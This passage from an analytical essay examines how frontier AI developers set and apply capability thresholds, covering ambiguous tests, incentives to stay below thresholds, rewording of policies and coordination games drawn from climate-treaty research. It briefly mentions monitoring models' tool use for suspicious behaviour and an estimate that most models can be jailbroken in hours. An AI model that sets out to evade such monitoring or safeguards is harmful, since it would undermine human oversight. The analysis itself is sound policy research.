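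The two statements are compatible, because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling that it expects as well as one that it observes. The company can therefore act even earlier, on a forecast, before any model has entered the zone of ambiguity. Allowing this makes sense because Anthropic had acknowledged to investors that it had in the past failed to notice an acceleration until after it happened, and that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. But outsiders can't check the determination. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant, or how much acceleration it expected and when.

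It is less clear what Anthropic did as a result. In the filing, it wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. The Financial Times reported just before the listing that the company had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to check its models' goals systematically and carry out ambitious security research. But Anthropic had already listed the records among its public goals in February, so it would presumably have worked on them anyway.

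On 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced larger steps. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company would wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. These measures suit a company that thinks AI is speeding up its own research. But Amodei called the delay a proactive step, taken mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, so it is unclear whether the threshold had much to do with the decision.

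### False alarms and delays

A developer that acts on suspicion will sometimes be wrong. Let F be the cost of a month of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, D the net loss from a month without safeguards that were needed, and p the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Acting is worthwhile when

p × D > (1 − p) × F

or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + D). Suppose a developer acts unless it is 95 percent sure that the model is below the threshold, so that it acts once p reaches 5 percent. That is the right rule if D is 19 times F. A developer that waits until it is 95 percent sure of danger is behaving as if F were 19 times D. For help with biological weapons, that second ratio is very hard to defend. The choice between the two burdens of proof is mostly a judgement about the relative costs of the two mistakes.

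If risk rises smoothly, D isn't a fixed number, which complicates this a little. As in the cut-off calculation, mistakes near the threshold do little harm, so neither kind of mistake matters much if the zone of ambiguity is narrow. If the zone is wide, a model that nobody can classify might be far above the threshold, so the argument for acting on suspicion is strongest when the tests are worst.

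But safeguards adopted on a false alarm still burden developers and users. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors, and wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It also warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1, knowing that its classifiers would block some harmless requests.

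In cybersecurity, a false alarm can make people less safe, because defenders use the same abilities to find and repair flaws. F is therefore larger relative to D than in biology, where few people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous details. Both companies partly address this by giving vetted users more access, which does less harm than choosing one level of protection for everyone.

The effects of delay can also be harder to undo than those of a false alarm. A company can loosen a classifier in an afternoon, and OpenAI restarted its large training run within weeks. But nobody can take back instructions that a model has given to a terrorist, or retrieve stolen weights.

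So far, companies have been able to act on suspicion because the safeguards were feasible, but that may not last. Anthropic noted in February 2026 that RAND considers its highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible", and that stopping the most capable attackers would probably require help from national security agencies. If the next tier of safeguards doesn't exist, a company that promises to apply it on suspicion would have to stop whenever it suspected that it had reached the threshold. A false alarm could then make the company lose its place in the industry, which would give it a strong reason to overlook signs that it may have reached the threshold. Anthropic revised its policy before it got to that point, and no longer promises to meet such requirements alone.

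### Whether the threshold still did any work

If companies act before anyone knows whether a model has reached a threshold, a sceptic could fairly ask what the threshold is for. On this view, the companies' decisions in 2025 and 2026 were judgements about risk that they described in terms of levels.

The threshold seems to have shaped Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards even though the company acted before confirming that a model had crossed it. Staff knew from the threshold what to look for and what to build long before they had to decide anything, and Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers. Inconclusive test results required a response only because the company had to rule out a stated ability. Starting early did not make the response gradual, since a whole package of safeguards still arrived with one model.

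OpenAI's handling of Astra followed the evidence more closely. The company tightened controls on 7 August, kept some training on hold as it learned more, and settled the terms of release after it had confirmed the threshold. It also varies its monitoring with capability. It monitors training and tests that involve tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it monitors all of Astra's work with tools. A company could run a system like this whether or not it believed that danger comes in discrete levels.

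The sceptic has a better case about OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity. Once the company was planning as though any new model could reach that level, it did little to distinguish new models from one another. This will happen to any fixed threshold as models improve. It does little harm if there is a higher threshold still to reach, but OpenAI has none above Critical.

The sceptic's best example is automated research. Anthropic took precautions before it reached the threshold and changed the threshold's wording along the way. It then declared the threshold met based on forecasts it did not publish, and later announced its most demanding measures without clearly linking them to the declaration. Each step may have been sensible, but together they make it hard to name anything Anthropic did only because it had reached the threshold.

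## How a threshold changes the behaviour of the company it binds

The companies that make these commitments also word the thresholds, run the tests and pay for the safeguards. When crossing a threshold brings a large cost, a company can gain a lot by staying just below it, or by deciding that it has stayed below.

Whether risk comes in steps matters a great deal for this part of a tiered commitment. If risk rises like the staircase in the first section, a company that held its model at 39 to avoid a threshold at 40 would make everyone safer. If it follows the smooth curve, holding back would remove little of the danger, and people would go without the new safeguards.

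### What staying below the line is worth

The invented package of safeguards costs $400 million a year and is worth adopting from c = 2.32. Suppose the developer bears the whole cost and earns $200 million a year for each unit of capability. If it can build a model at c = 3, it could release that model with the package, limit the model's capability to just under the cut-off, or judge that the model falls below the cut-off and release it without the package.

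| Choice | Revenue | Cost of safeguards | Developer keeps | Expected loss to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release at c = 3 with the package | $600 million | $400 million | $200 million | $160 million |
| Hold the model just below 2.32 | $464 million | 0 | $464 million | $500 million |
| Release at c = 3, judged to be below 2.32 | $600 million | 0 | $600 million | $800 million |

The developer earns $264 million more by holding back than by releasing the stronger model with safeguards. The developer would have to reach c = 4.32 to earn as much above the cut-off as just below it. It earns the most if it misjudges the model, but everyone else's expected loss is then five times what it would be under the safeguarded release. These figures leave out the developer's reputation, its legal liability and its staff's concern about safety, all of which should counter these incentives.

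### Firms with 49 employees

Economists call this kind of jump in cost a notch. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) studied income tax in Pakistan, where a person's tax bill jumps at certain incomes. These jumps give people a strong incentive to report incomes just below the line. Reported incomes cluster there, which economists call bunching, and few fall just above it.

To measure bunching, researchers fit a smooth curve to the parts of the distribution well away from the line. The curve estimates how many people would be at each income without the notch, so researchers can count the excess below the line and the shortfall above it. Some people stay in the range where earning less would leave them better off. *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* uses the number of these people to estimate how many people fail to respond to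 the incentive, perhaps because they can't easily change what they earn.

French firms, for example, must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties, once they have 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees, followed by a sharp drop. They also found fewer large firms than the pattern among small ones would predict. From these findings, they estimated that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

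Those estimates assume that firms really stay small. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, found that the peak at 49 appears in the sizes employers declare on their tax returns but disappears when firm size is rebuilt from social security records of individual workers. Many employers had apparently grown past 50 and declared fewer. They also found that whether a firm set up a works council or a profit-sharing scheme depended on its declared size. The legal headcount is complicated to calculate and hard to check, and in practice employers face no penalty for getting it wrong. The economic cost of the rules may therefore be smaller than the earlier study's estimates, but workers in firms that under-report go without protections the law gives them.

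Like those employers, AI developers report on themselves, using capability tests that outsiders can rarely repeat. Some laws set thresholds by the amount of computation used in training, and a cluster of models just below one could suggest that developers were avoiding it. But such a cluster would be harder to find than the one in France, where the researchers could count a whole country's firms. Only a few companies train models near the frontier, and they don't always disclose how much computation they use. With so few companies, a gap above the threshold could easily be chance. It is unclear whether developers already keep models below such thresholds, so individual decisions provide better evidence.

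### Reading ambiguous tests

Karnofsky described the pressure from inside Anthropic in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in February 2026. The company's leaders then saw a reasonable chance that models would cross its next thresholds for weapons and automated research within two years. People generally read the old policy as requiring protection against state-backed attackers once that happened. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much.

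Announcing that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have damaged the company severely, and he expected it to bring little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic "actually made unreasonable calls", but he wished the company were not in that position.

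Outsiders can't easily check that denial. Karnofsky was defending a new policy without those consequences, so he had a reason to emphasise the pressure. Still, employees rarely volunteer that their company's risk assessments are under pressure, which makes his account more believable. The pressure could matter even if nobody lied, because a careful person can defend either answer in the zone of ambiguity, and people whose company would suffer from one answer may find the other more convincing.

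Anthropic switched to ASL-3 early despite the incentive to read tests favourably, but it could keep releasing models once those safeguards were in place. It expected to have to stop at the next thresholds. The strength of the incentive probably depends less on whether a threshold exists than on how much a company loses by crossing it.

### Rewording the threshold

A company can also change its thresholds. Thresholds written years in advance will often need correcting, so a revision isn't evidence of bad faith. A revision deserves more suspicion if it makes a threshold harder to reach just as models approach it, or if the company doesn't explain the change.

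In 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for self-copying models into a checkpoint, on the grounds that the original level did not call for ASL-3. This removed an automatic consequence, but the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that the same revision added a threshold for AI research, so it did not simply loosen the policy. A critic concluded in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the company hadn't clearly changed its policy. It had either used a bad warning test or come to think that the original tasks were very easy, without mentioning this in its report on the tests. The critic also apologised for an earlier version of the accusation and corrected it.

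The 2026 revisions to the automated-research threshold are harder to judge. In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) used the pace of 2018 to 2024 as the baseline for its two-years-in-one test. In April, *Version 3.1* (2026) replaced that fixed comparison. The threshold would now be met if models could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress ran at twice the pace expected without significant help from AI and automation plausibly explained much of the difference. Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications, but acknowledged that some of those to this threshold were substantive.

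In July it added a second comparison, which requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much. Suppose effective compute doubled three times a year before AI contributed much and still does, but would have slowed to 1.5 doublings a year without AI. AI has then doubled the pace under the April comparison, but the July comparison would require six doublings a year. The July text also requires that further acceleration "seems likely", whereas the April text required only that it "could" follow.

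Anthropic explained that if the overall pace is constant or slowing, there may be good reason to expect it to stay that way instead of accelerating, even if the pace would be far slower without AI. This is sensible because the threshold is supposed to mark the start of runaway acceleration. But the July changes also made the threshold harder to reach while models were getting close to it.

Anthropic nevertheless declared the threshold met in November, which counts against the idea that it had reworded the threshold to avoid crossing it. By then, crossing it required much less of the company. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the February rewrite replaced a commitment to pause at this threshold with one to pursue goals in a public roadmap. The weaker requirement may have made the declaration easier, as the economics of notches would predict, though one case can't establish that.

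A single revision can also make a threshold harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. The old version covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. The new one requires a model to be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, which sounds more demanding, but damage comparable to that of Covid-19 is now enough.

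Many critics cared more about the February rewrite itself. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous among those Anthropic abandoned. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy tied the company's hands, and calls the change a broken promise. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revision, though he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it would pause alone. He thinks people should judge a change on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is wrong. That is reasonable for a policy meant to help a company learn from its mistakes, but less reassuring to anyone who relied on the policy as a promise.

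The suspicious reading fits xAI better. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that a draft of xAI's policy contained specific capability thresholds. xAI's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack, and the final policy in August left the thresholds out. Google DeepMind had also replaced a threshold of roughly twice the 2020–2024 pace of AI research with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates". The study found no clear justification for such changes at either company.

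OpenAI kept a threshold but made its consequences less certain. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and determine that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

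Some critics thought the clause defeated the purpose of having a threshold. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions. The four conditions are stricter than that suggests, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. Outsiders could easily check only one of them, the public admission.

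### Small steps and slow harms

A developer that has to reassess its models only after a large improvement could release a series of models, each slightly stronger than the last. Suppose a rule requires tests after effective compute grows fourfold, and each of six releases has 1.3 times the effective compute of the one before, for a total increase of about 4.8-fold. The sixth release needs testing if the company measures growth from the last model it tested, but none of the six does if it measures from the last model it released.

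Anthropic's current policy avoids most of this problem. It commits the company to an analysis whenever it releases a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public, so several small improvements can together require a new analysis. The company still decides what "significantly" means, but it also commits to a risk report every three to six months, however small the improvements.

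Definitions can create a similar gap. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told them that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models. Frequent small releases also have an innocent explanation. OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it was building automated tests to keep up.

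Thresholds can also draw attention away from harm that builds up slowly. In its April 2025 update, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. A risk now had to meet five criteria to be tracked, including that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". A model that shifted public opinion slightly in thousands of conversations might never meet that criterion, even if the total effect was large.

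OpenAI planned to handle persuasion by other means, including investigating misuse and limiting political campaigning. A safety researcher outside the company told Goldman and Kahn that this seemed reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. Bogen thought it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems seemed close to posing them. Both could be right, since a risk that is hard to test for is a poor basis for a threshold but can still cause a lot of damage.

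Even when a company tracks a risk, its staff may work on whatever the policy specifies. Karnofsky thinks the push for ASL-3 security focused Anthropic on a few measures, especially limits on how quickly data can leave its systems, which make model weights harder to steal. He worries the company may have underinvested in many smaller, "unsexy" improvements that would protect it against a wider range of attacks.

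### How much the policies leave to judgement

These incentives have more effect when a policy is vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the research organisation SaferAI first published in December 2025, measured how much twelve developers had committed to. The researchers scored each policy from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for each score. They weighted four areas equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing decisions about them. One researcher made the first assessment in each area, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

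Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, and OpenAI was second with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 percent. A policy that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54. Eight of the twelve developers scored 10 percent or less for putting numbers on their thresholds. None set a measurable standard for protection against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. None scored above 50 percent for its commitment to stop development if safeguards fell short, and seven scored zero for internal audit.

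The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard for a young field, so the particular gaps are more informative than the low totals. They assessed only what the policies contain, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Their score for Anthropic predates the 2026 rewrite. SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24 percent. These findings don't show whether companies bend their judgements, but they suggest that outsiders would often struggle to notice if they did.

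More precise thresholds would help, but a company that can't dispute whether its model has passed a numerical limit still has a reason to hold the model just below the limit or to change the number.

### What the deadline achieved

The burden of meeting a threshold's requirements can tempt a company to stay below it, but can also make the company prepare to cross it. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would have been easier to jailbreak for help with weapons without a policy very much like the one it had. Researchers prioritized the company's classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. Without a shared public goal, he thinks, some of the staff involved would have prioritized the work and others wouldn't, and the protection would have been weak.

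He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. The commenter who accused Anthropic of breaking its promise was more dismissive, estimating that someone could jailbreak practically any model with about ten hours' work, which would hardly slow down anyone seriously trying to build a weapon. But the commenter had spent only about five hours thinking about the question and acknowledged they might be wrong. The deadline clearly produced a lot of work on classifiers, but it is harder to establish how much safer that work made people.

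The next tier didn't have the same effect. Karnofsky found that the urgency had gone because the goals were daunting and abstract. Staff could gamble on projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon. He concluded that a deadline works best when the target is "ambitious but achievable". This may be because, as in the invented example, finishing the safeguards in time lets a company keep selling stronger models. A company that can't finish them in time can avoid stopping only by staying below the threshold, moving it, or concluding that its model hasn't reached it.

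A graded policy would weaken the temptation. Under the earlier gradual spending rule, a developer at c = 3 would spend about $291 million a year. Underestimating its model by a tenth of a unit would save it about $17 million, whereas the same error at the hard cut-off could save $400 million. Each extra unit of capability would add $172 million in safeguard spending and $200 million in revenue, so the developer would also have no reason to hold a model back at any particular point. But falling slightly behind on safeguards would also have little consequence for the developer, and its departments would have no shared deadline for finishing their work.

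Karnofsky doubts that the threat of a halt mattered most. He thinks the policy influenced Anthropic mainly because everyone there knew that a goal was public and had the leadership's support. The roadmap that replaced the old requirements relies on the same effect. Anthropic calls its contents public goals rather than "hard commitments", and says it will try not to weaken them simply because it failed to achieve them. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to provide a strong incentive, though weaker than the prospect of having to stop training. He is optimistic that this approach will work but says the question is still open.

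The roadmap doesn't show whether a graded policy can have the same force as a hard threshold, because it mainly softened the penalty for missing a goal rather than making safeguards rise smoothly with capability. Those are separate choices. Kolber's $10-per-mile speeding fine, for example, is graded, but drivers still have to pay it. A graded safety policy could be just as strict, but someone other than the developer would probably have to enforce it.

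## Whether fixed triggers help rivals coordinate when risk is smooth

A developer that pauses to build safeguards may fall behind rivals that carry on. Fixed thresholds might ease this problem by giving every company the same moment to act, which a policy of tightening safeguards a little with each new model would not do. That would be a good reason to keep fixed levels even if risk rises smoothly, but the best-known theory of how thresholds help rivals cooperate assumes that harm jumps.

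The theory is easy to misapply because people use "threshold" for three different things. A natural jump is a point where harm suddenly rises, as when fishing pushes a species below the smallest population that can survive. An agreed jump is a sudden change that people build into their own incentives, for example by refusing to trade with countries that stay outside a treaty. A conspicuous number helps only because everyone notices it and expects others to notice it too, since it changes neither the harm nor the incentives. Most capability thresholds are at best of this third kind, and those defined by phrases such as "significant help" are not very conspicuous.

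### A game for five developers

Suppose five developers can each adopt a package of safeguards that costs 3.5 units. If harm is smooth, each adoption is worth 1 unit to every one of the five, since an accident at any company would hurt them all. If all five adopt, each gains 5 units at a cost of 3.5, for a net gain of 1.5. But whatever the others do, a developer's own adoption costs it 3.5 units and brings it only 1, so it does better by not adopting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because all five would be better off if everyone adopted than if no one did.

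Now suppose the safeguards achieve nothing until all five developers have them, and then each developer gains the same 5 units. Economists call this a threshold public good, a shared benefit that appears only once contributions reach a set amount. If the other four adopt, the fifth gains a net 1.5 units by adopting and nothing by holding out, so it adopts without any threat of punishment. If the others hold out, a developer that adopts alone loses 3.5 units. Both "everyone adopts" and "nobody adopts" are therefore stable, which makes this a coordination game, and each developer mainly needs to be confident that the others will adopt.

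When harm is smooth, the five developers could try to get the same effect by signing an agreement that obliges them to adopt only if all five sign. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is a developer's payoff from taking part and the second is its payoff from staying out.

| Other developers taking part | Smooth harm | Natural jump at five | Smooth harm with an all-five agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
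| 0 | −2.5 or 0 | −3.5 or 0 | 0 or 0 |
| 1 | −1.5 or 1 | −3.5 or 0 | 0 or 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 or 2 | −3.5 or 0 | 0 or 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 or 3 | −3.5 or 0 | 0 or 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 or 4 | 1.5 or 0 | 1.5 or 0 |

In theory, the agreement is even better than the natural jump, because a developer loses nothing by signing if others refuse. But it requires four developers to be willing to go without safeguards if the fifth refuses to sign. Harm is still smooth, so the four would each gain 0.5 units by adopting safeguards anyway. A fifth developer that expects them to do so will refuse to sign and gain 4 units without adopting safeguards itself.

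A rule that needs only four signatures is more believable. If one of the four left, the other three would lose 0.5 each by continuing their safeguards, so they would stop. The likely result is an agreement among four developers, each of whom would rather have been the fifth, outside it. With a natural jump at five, the four would not be tempted to go ahead without the fifth, because their safeguards would be worthless.

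### Why a known cliff disciplines countries

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, worked out this logic for countries that emit greenhouse gases. Each country i chooses how much to cut its emissions, qᵢ, and Q is the total of everyone's cuts. The country's payoff is

bQ − cqᵢ²/2, minus X if Q falls short of the threshold

Here b is the benefit each country gets from slower gradual warming when emissions are cut by one unit, c determines how quickly the cost of cutting emissions rises, and X is the loss each country would suffer in a catastrophe.

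In one of Barrett's examples there are 20 countries, b and c are both 1, and the threshold is 600 units, so each country's share is 30. Doing its share costs a country 30²/2, or 450. If it cut only the one unit that self-interest would justify, its cost would fall to 0.5, but it would lose 29 units of benefit from slower warming. Cheating therefore gains it 420.5. If it would lose more than that from the resulting catastrophe, it keeps its promise, and in Barrett's words "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

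Avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the countries as a group if each would otherwise lose at least 50. If the loss is between 50 and 420.5, all 20 would gain by meeting the threshold together, but each would gain more by dropping out. Barrett finds that with these numbers no treaty can stop countries from dropping out. The best sustainable treaty has three members, which cut 3 units each while the other 17 countries cut 1 each, for a total of 26 when the threshold is 600.

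Even the threat of a very costly catastrophe won't keep countries to a treaty if nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose the loss is 1,000, which is easily enough to hold the treaty together when everyone knows that the threshold is 600. If the threshold could instead lie anywhere between 400 and 800, one more unit of cuts lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/400, which is worth 2.5 to the country that makes it. Adding the benefit of slower warming brings this to 3.5, but the unit costs the country about 30. The country will therefore cut much less, even though the unit would have been worth 70 to the 20 countries together. Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't weaken the incentive to cut in this way, because countries can use the average loss.

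A sudden jump in danger at an unknown point therefore looks to each country like a gradual rise in risk. Two people could disagree about whether AI danger comes in discrete levels and still predict the same behaviour from rival developers, as long as neither could say where the levels were. A natural jump would help rival developers coordinate only if they agreed quite closely on where it was.

Unlike with climate change, a single AI developer might cause the catastrophe however much the others do to prevent it. That would make a known cliff an even more effective deterrent. If everyone knew that any model above 70 on the earlier capability scale would cause a disaster as bad for its maker as for anyone else, no company would need a treaty to stay below 70. If risk instead rises smoothly, a developer might gain 10 units from a slightly stronger model that adds 30 units of expected harm, spread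 evenly over the five companies. The developer bears only 6 of those 30 units, so it goes ahead, and the five companies together end up 20 units worse off.

### What players did in the laboratory

Milinski and colleagues (2008) ran an early experiment on this problem, which Barrett describes. Ten groups of six students played for ten rounds. Each student started with €40 and, without communicating with the others, put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund each round. If a group collected €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, each member lost everything with a probability of 90 percent. Paying €2 a round would have left everyone with €20, while members of a group that paid nothing could expect to keep an average of €4 each. Only five of the ten groups reached €120.

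Barrett thinks the groups failed mainly because they could not talk, and calculates that a treaty would have solved the problem. If one player left the treaty, the other five would do best to pay €84 between them. The player who left would then have to choose between paying the last €36 and taking the gamble. Either choice is worth €4, compared with €20 for staying in.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let their players communicate. They put 400 students into groups of ten, and each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount for themselves, but neither was binding. In some groups, every member lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. Other groups faced a loss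 of unknown size (€10 to €20), an unknown threshold (100 to 200 chips), or both, and a computerised spinning wheel set these values after the players had bought their chips.

| What the players did not know | Average proposal for the group | Average pledge per player | Average number of chips the group bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151.9 | 14.7 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
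| Size of the loss | 149.1 | 14.4 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Location of the threshold | 166.3 | 15.8 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167.0 | 15.5 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

The two groups that failed with a known threshold each had one member who bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, most groups failed. Their players proposed more than the players who knew the threshold, but bought about half as much, and 82 percent of those who were unsure only about the threshold bought less than they had pledged. Their questionnaire answers suggest that they made proposals partly to encourage others to buy chips. An ambitious industry-wide target could be just as easy to announce when nobody knows how much safety is enough.

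The players needed to know the threshold very precisely to coordinate. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups should succeed when uncertainty is below a certain level and fail when it is above it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) report the success rates in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. When the threshold was exactly 150, 80 percent of groups avoided the loss. When it could be anywhere from 145 to 155, 40 percent did, and when it could be from 140 to 160, none did.

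An error of about 7 percent in either direction was therefore enough to ruin cooperation. AI developers can't measure danger nearly that precisely. Anthropic's models spent at least nine months in the zone of ambiguity for biological weapons. The comparison is loose, because the chips measured effort and Anthropic's tests measure ability, but it's hard to imagine anyone locating a dangerous capability to within a few percent.

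Tests might improve as models get closer to the danger. Hurlstone and colleagues studied a similar situation in an experiment with 240 people in groups of six. At first, groups knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. Only the narrower range helped groups coordinate, and it did not do so reliably.

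Two other results are more favourable to imperfect thresholds. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none. They also describe a study by Milinski and others in which groups had to reach an intermediate target by the middle of the game, which modestly raised their chance of meeting the final one. The intermediate target somewhat resembles a trigger that a company sets well below the dangerous level, though the players knew exactly where the final threshold was.

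### Jumps that people build

None of these players could choose the threshold or what happened when they missed it. AI companies choose both, so experiments in which an organiser adds a threshold to an ordinary shared good are in some ways closer to their situation. The organiser supplies the good only if contributions reach a set total, called a "provision point". *The Assurance Problem in a Laboratory Market* (Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker, 1989) found that this rule worked better when contributors got their money back if the total fell short. *VCM or PPM?* (Rondeau, Poe and Schulze, 2005) found that a provision point with a refund raised more than ordinary voluntary giving.

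These results support agreed thresholds in general, since the good itself had no natural threshold. But they depend on an organiser who will withhold the good unless the threshold is met. When the first few companies add safeguards, nobody can withhold the resulting safety, or should want to. If a developer threatened to remove its protection against weapons misuse unless all its rivals added theirs, the threat would be hard to believe, and dangerous if sincere.

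Penalizing outsiders in some other way is usually better. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that did not join. If a country would lose more from these restrictions than it gains by free riding, it will want to join as long as it expects the others to. In the five-developer game, a penalty of more than 2.5 units on any company outside the agreement would have the same effect, even though the harm would still be smooth. Large customers could impose such a penalty by refusing to buy from developers without adequate safeguards, and governments could do it by law.

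Countries can also agree on a technology that becomes more useful as more of them adopt it. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of MARPOL, a treaty that used equipment standards to reduce the oil that tankers release into the sea. Barrett adds that such standards may achieve less than an ideal treaty, so a group may have to accept a smaller benefit to get an agreement that lasts.

Security for AI models may work a little like this. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry protect their models against the strongest likely attackers not already bound by a credible safety regime. Members of such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. The security required of members would therefore cost somewhat less as more of the capable attackers joined, although members would still have to keep out thieves from outside the regime.

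### Lines that everyone can see

A threshold that changes nobody's incentives can still help people who want to coordinate and have several ways to do it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such a choice a focal point, an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it.

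Focal points appeared in the poker-chip games too. A group of ten could have divided 150 chips in countless ways, but when everyone knew the threshold, about half the players bought exactly 15, which Barrett and Dannenberg call "the obvious focal point". Once players had a reason to contribute, they could use the equal share to decide how much. When the threshold was uncertain, 15 was no longer the natural choice, and the most common purchases were no chips at all and 10 chips, which was every cheap chip a player could buy.

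Schelling also applied the idea to nuclear weapons. A small nuclear weapon can do less damage than a large conventional bombing raid, so the line between nuclear and conventional weapons does not mark a jump in destruction. He argued that the line still mattered because everyone recognised it and no stopping point beyond it was as obvious. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

This is probably the best precedent for a fixed level on a smooth scale. It shows that a line can matter for decades without a matching jump in harm. But if a country used a nuclear weapon, other governments would very likely notice and might retaliate. If an AI company decides privately that a model falls just short of giving "significant" help with a weapon, its rivals may never find out how close the decision was. A limit on training computation would be more visible, at least if companies disclosed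 how much they used, but it would be a poorer measure of what a model can do.

The climate goal of keeping warming below 2 °C has served as both a supposed natural jump in risk and a conspicuous number. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, governments attributed it to "the scientific view". Hurlstone and colleagues reply that no scientific view identifies 2 °C as the threshold for dangerous climate change. Dangerous thresholds probably exist, but their locations are highly uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that negotiators wanted the number to come from science because a threshold chosen by politicians would not have been credible. If so, the negotiators understood that a natural jump would restrain countries in a way that a round number would not.

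Jaeger and Jaeger (2011), in *Three views of two degrees*, instead defended the 2 °C goal as a focal point. On this reading, the goal can work even if danger doesn't begin at 2 °C, because it gives governments a shared target and they can stop arguing about whether to aim for 1.8 or 2.3.

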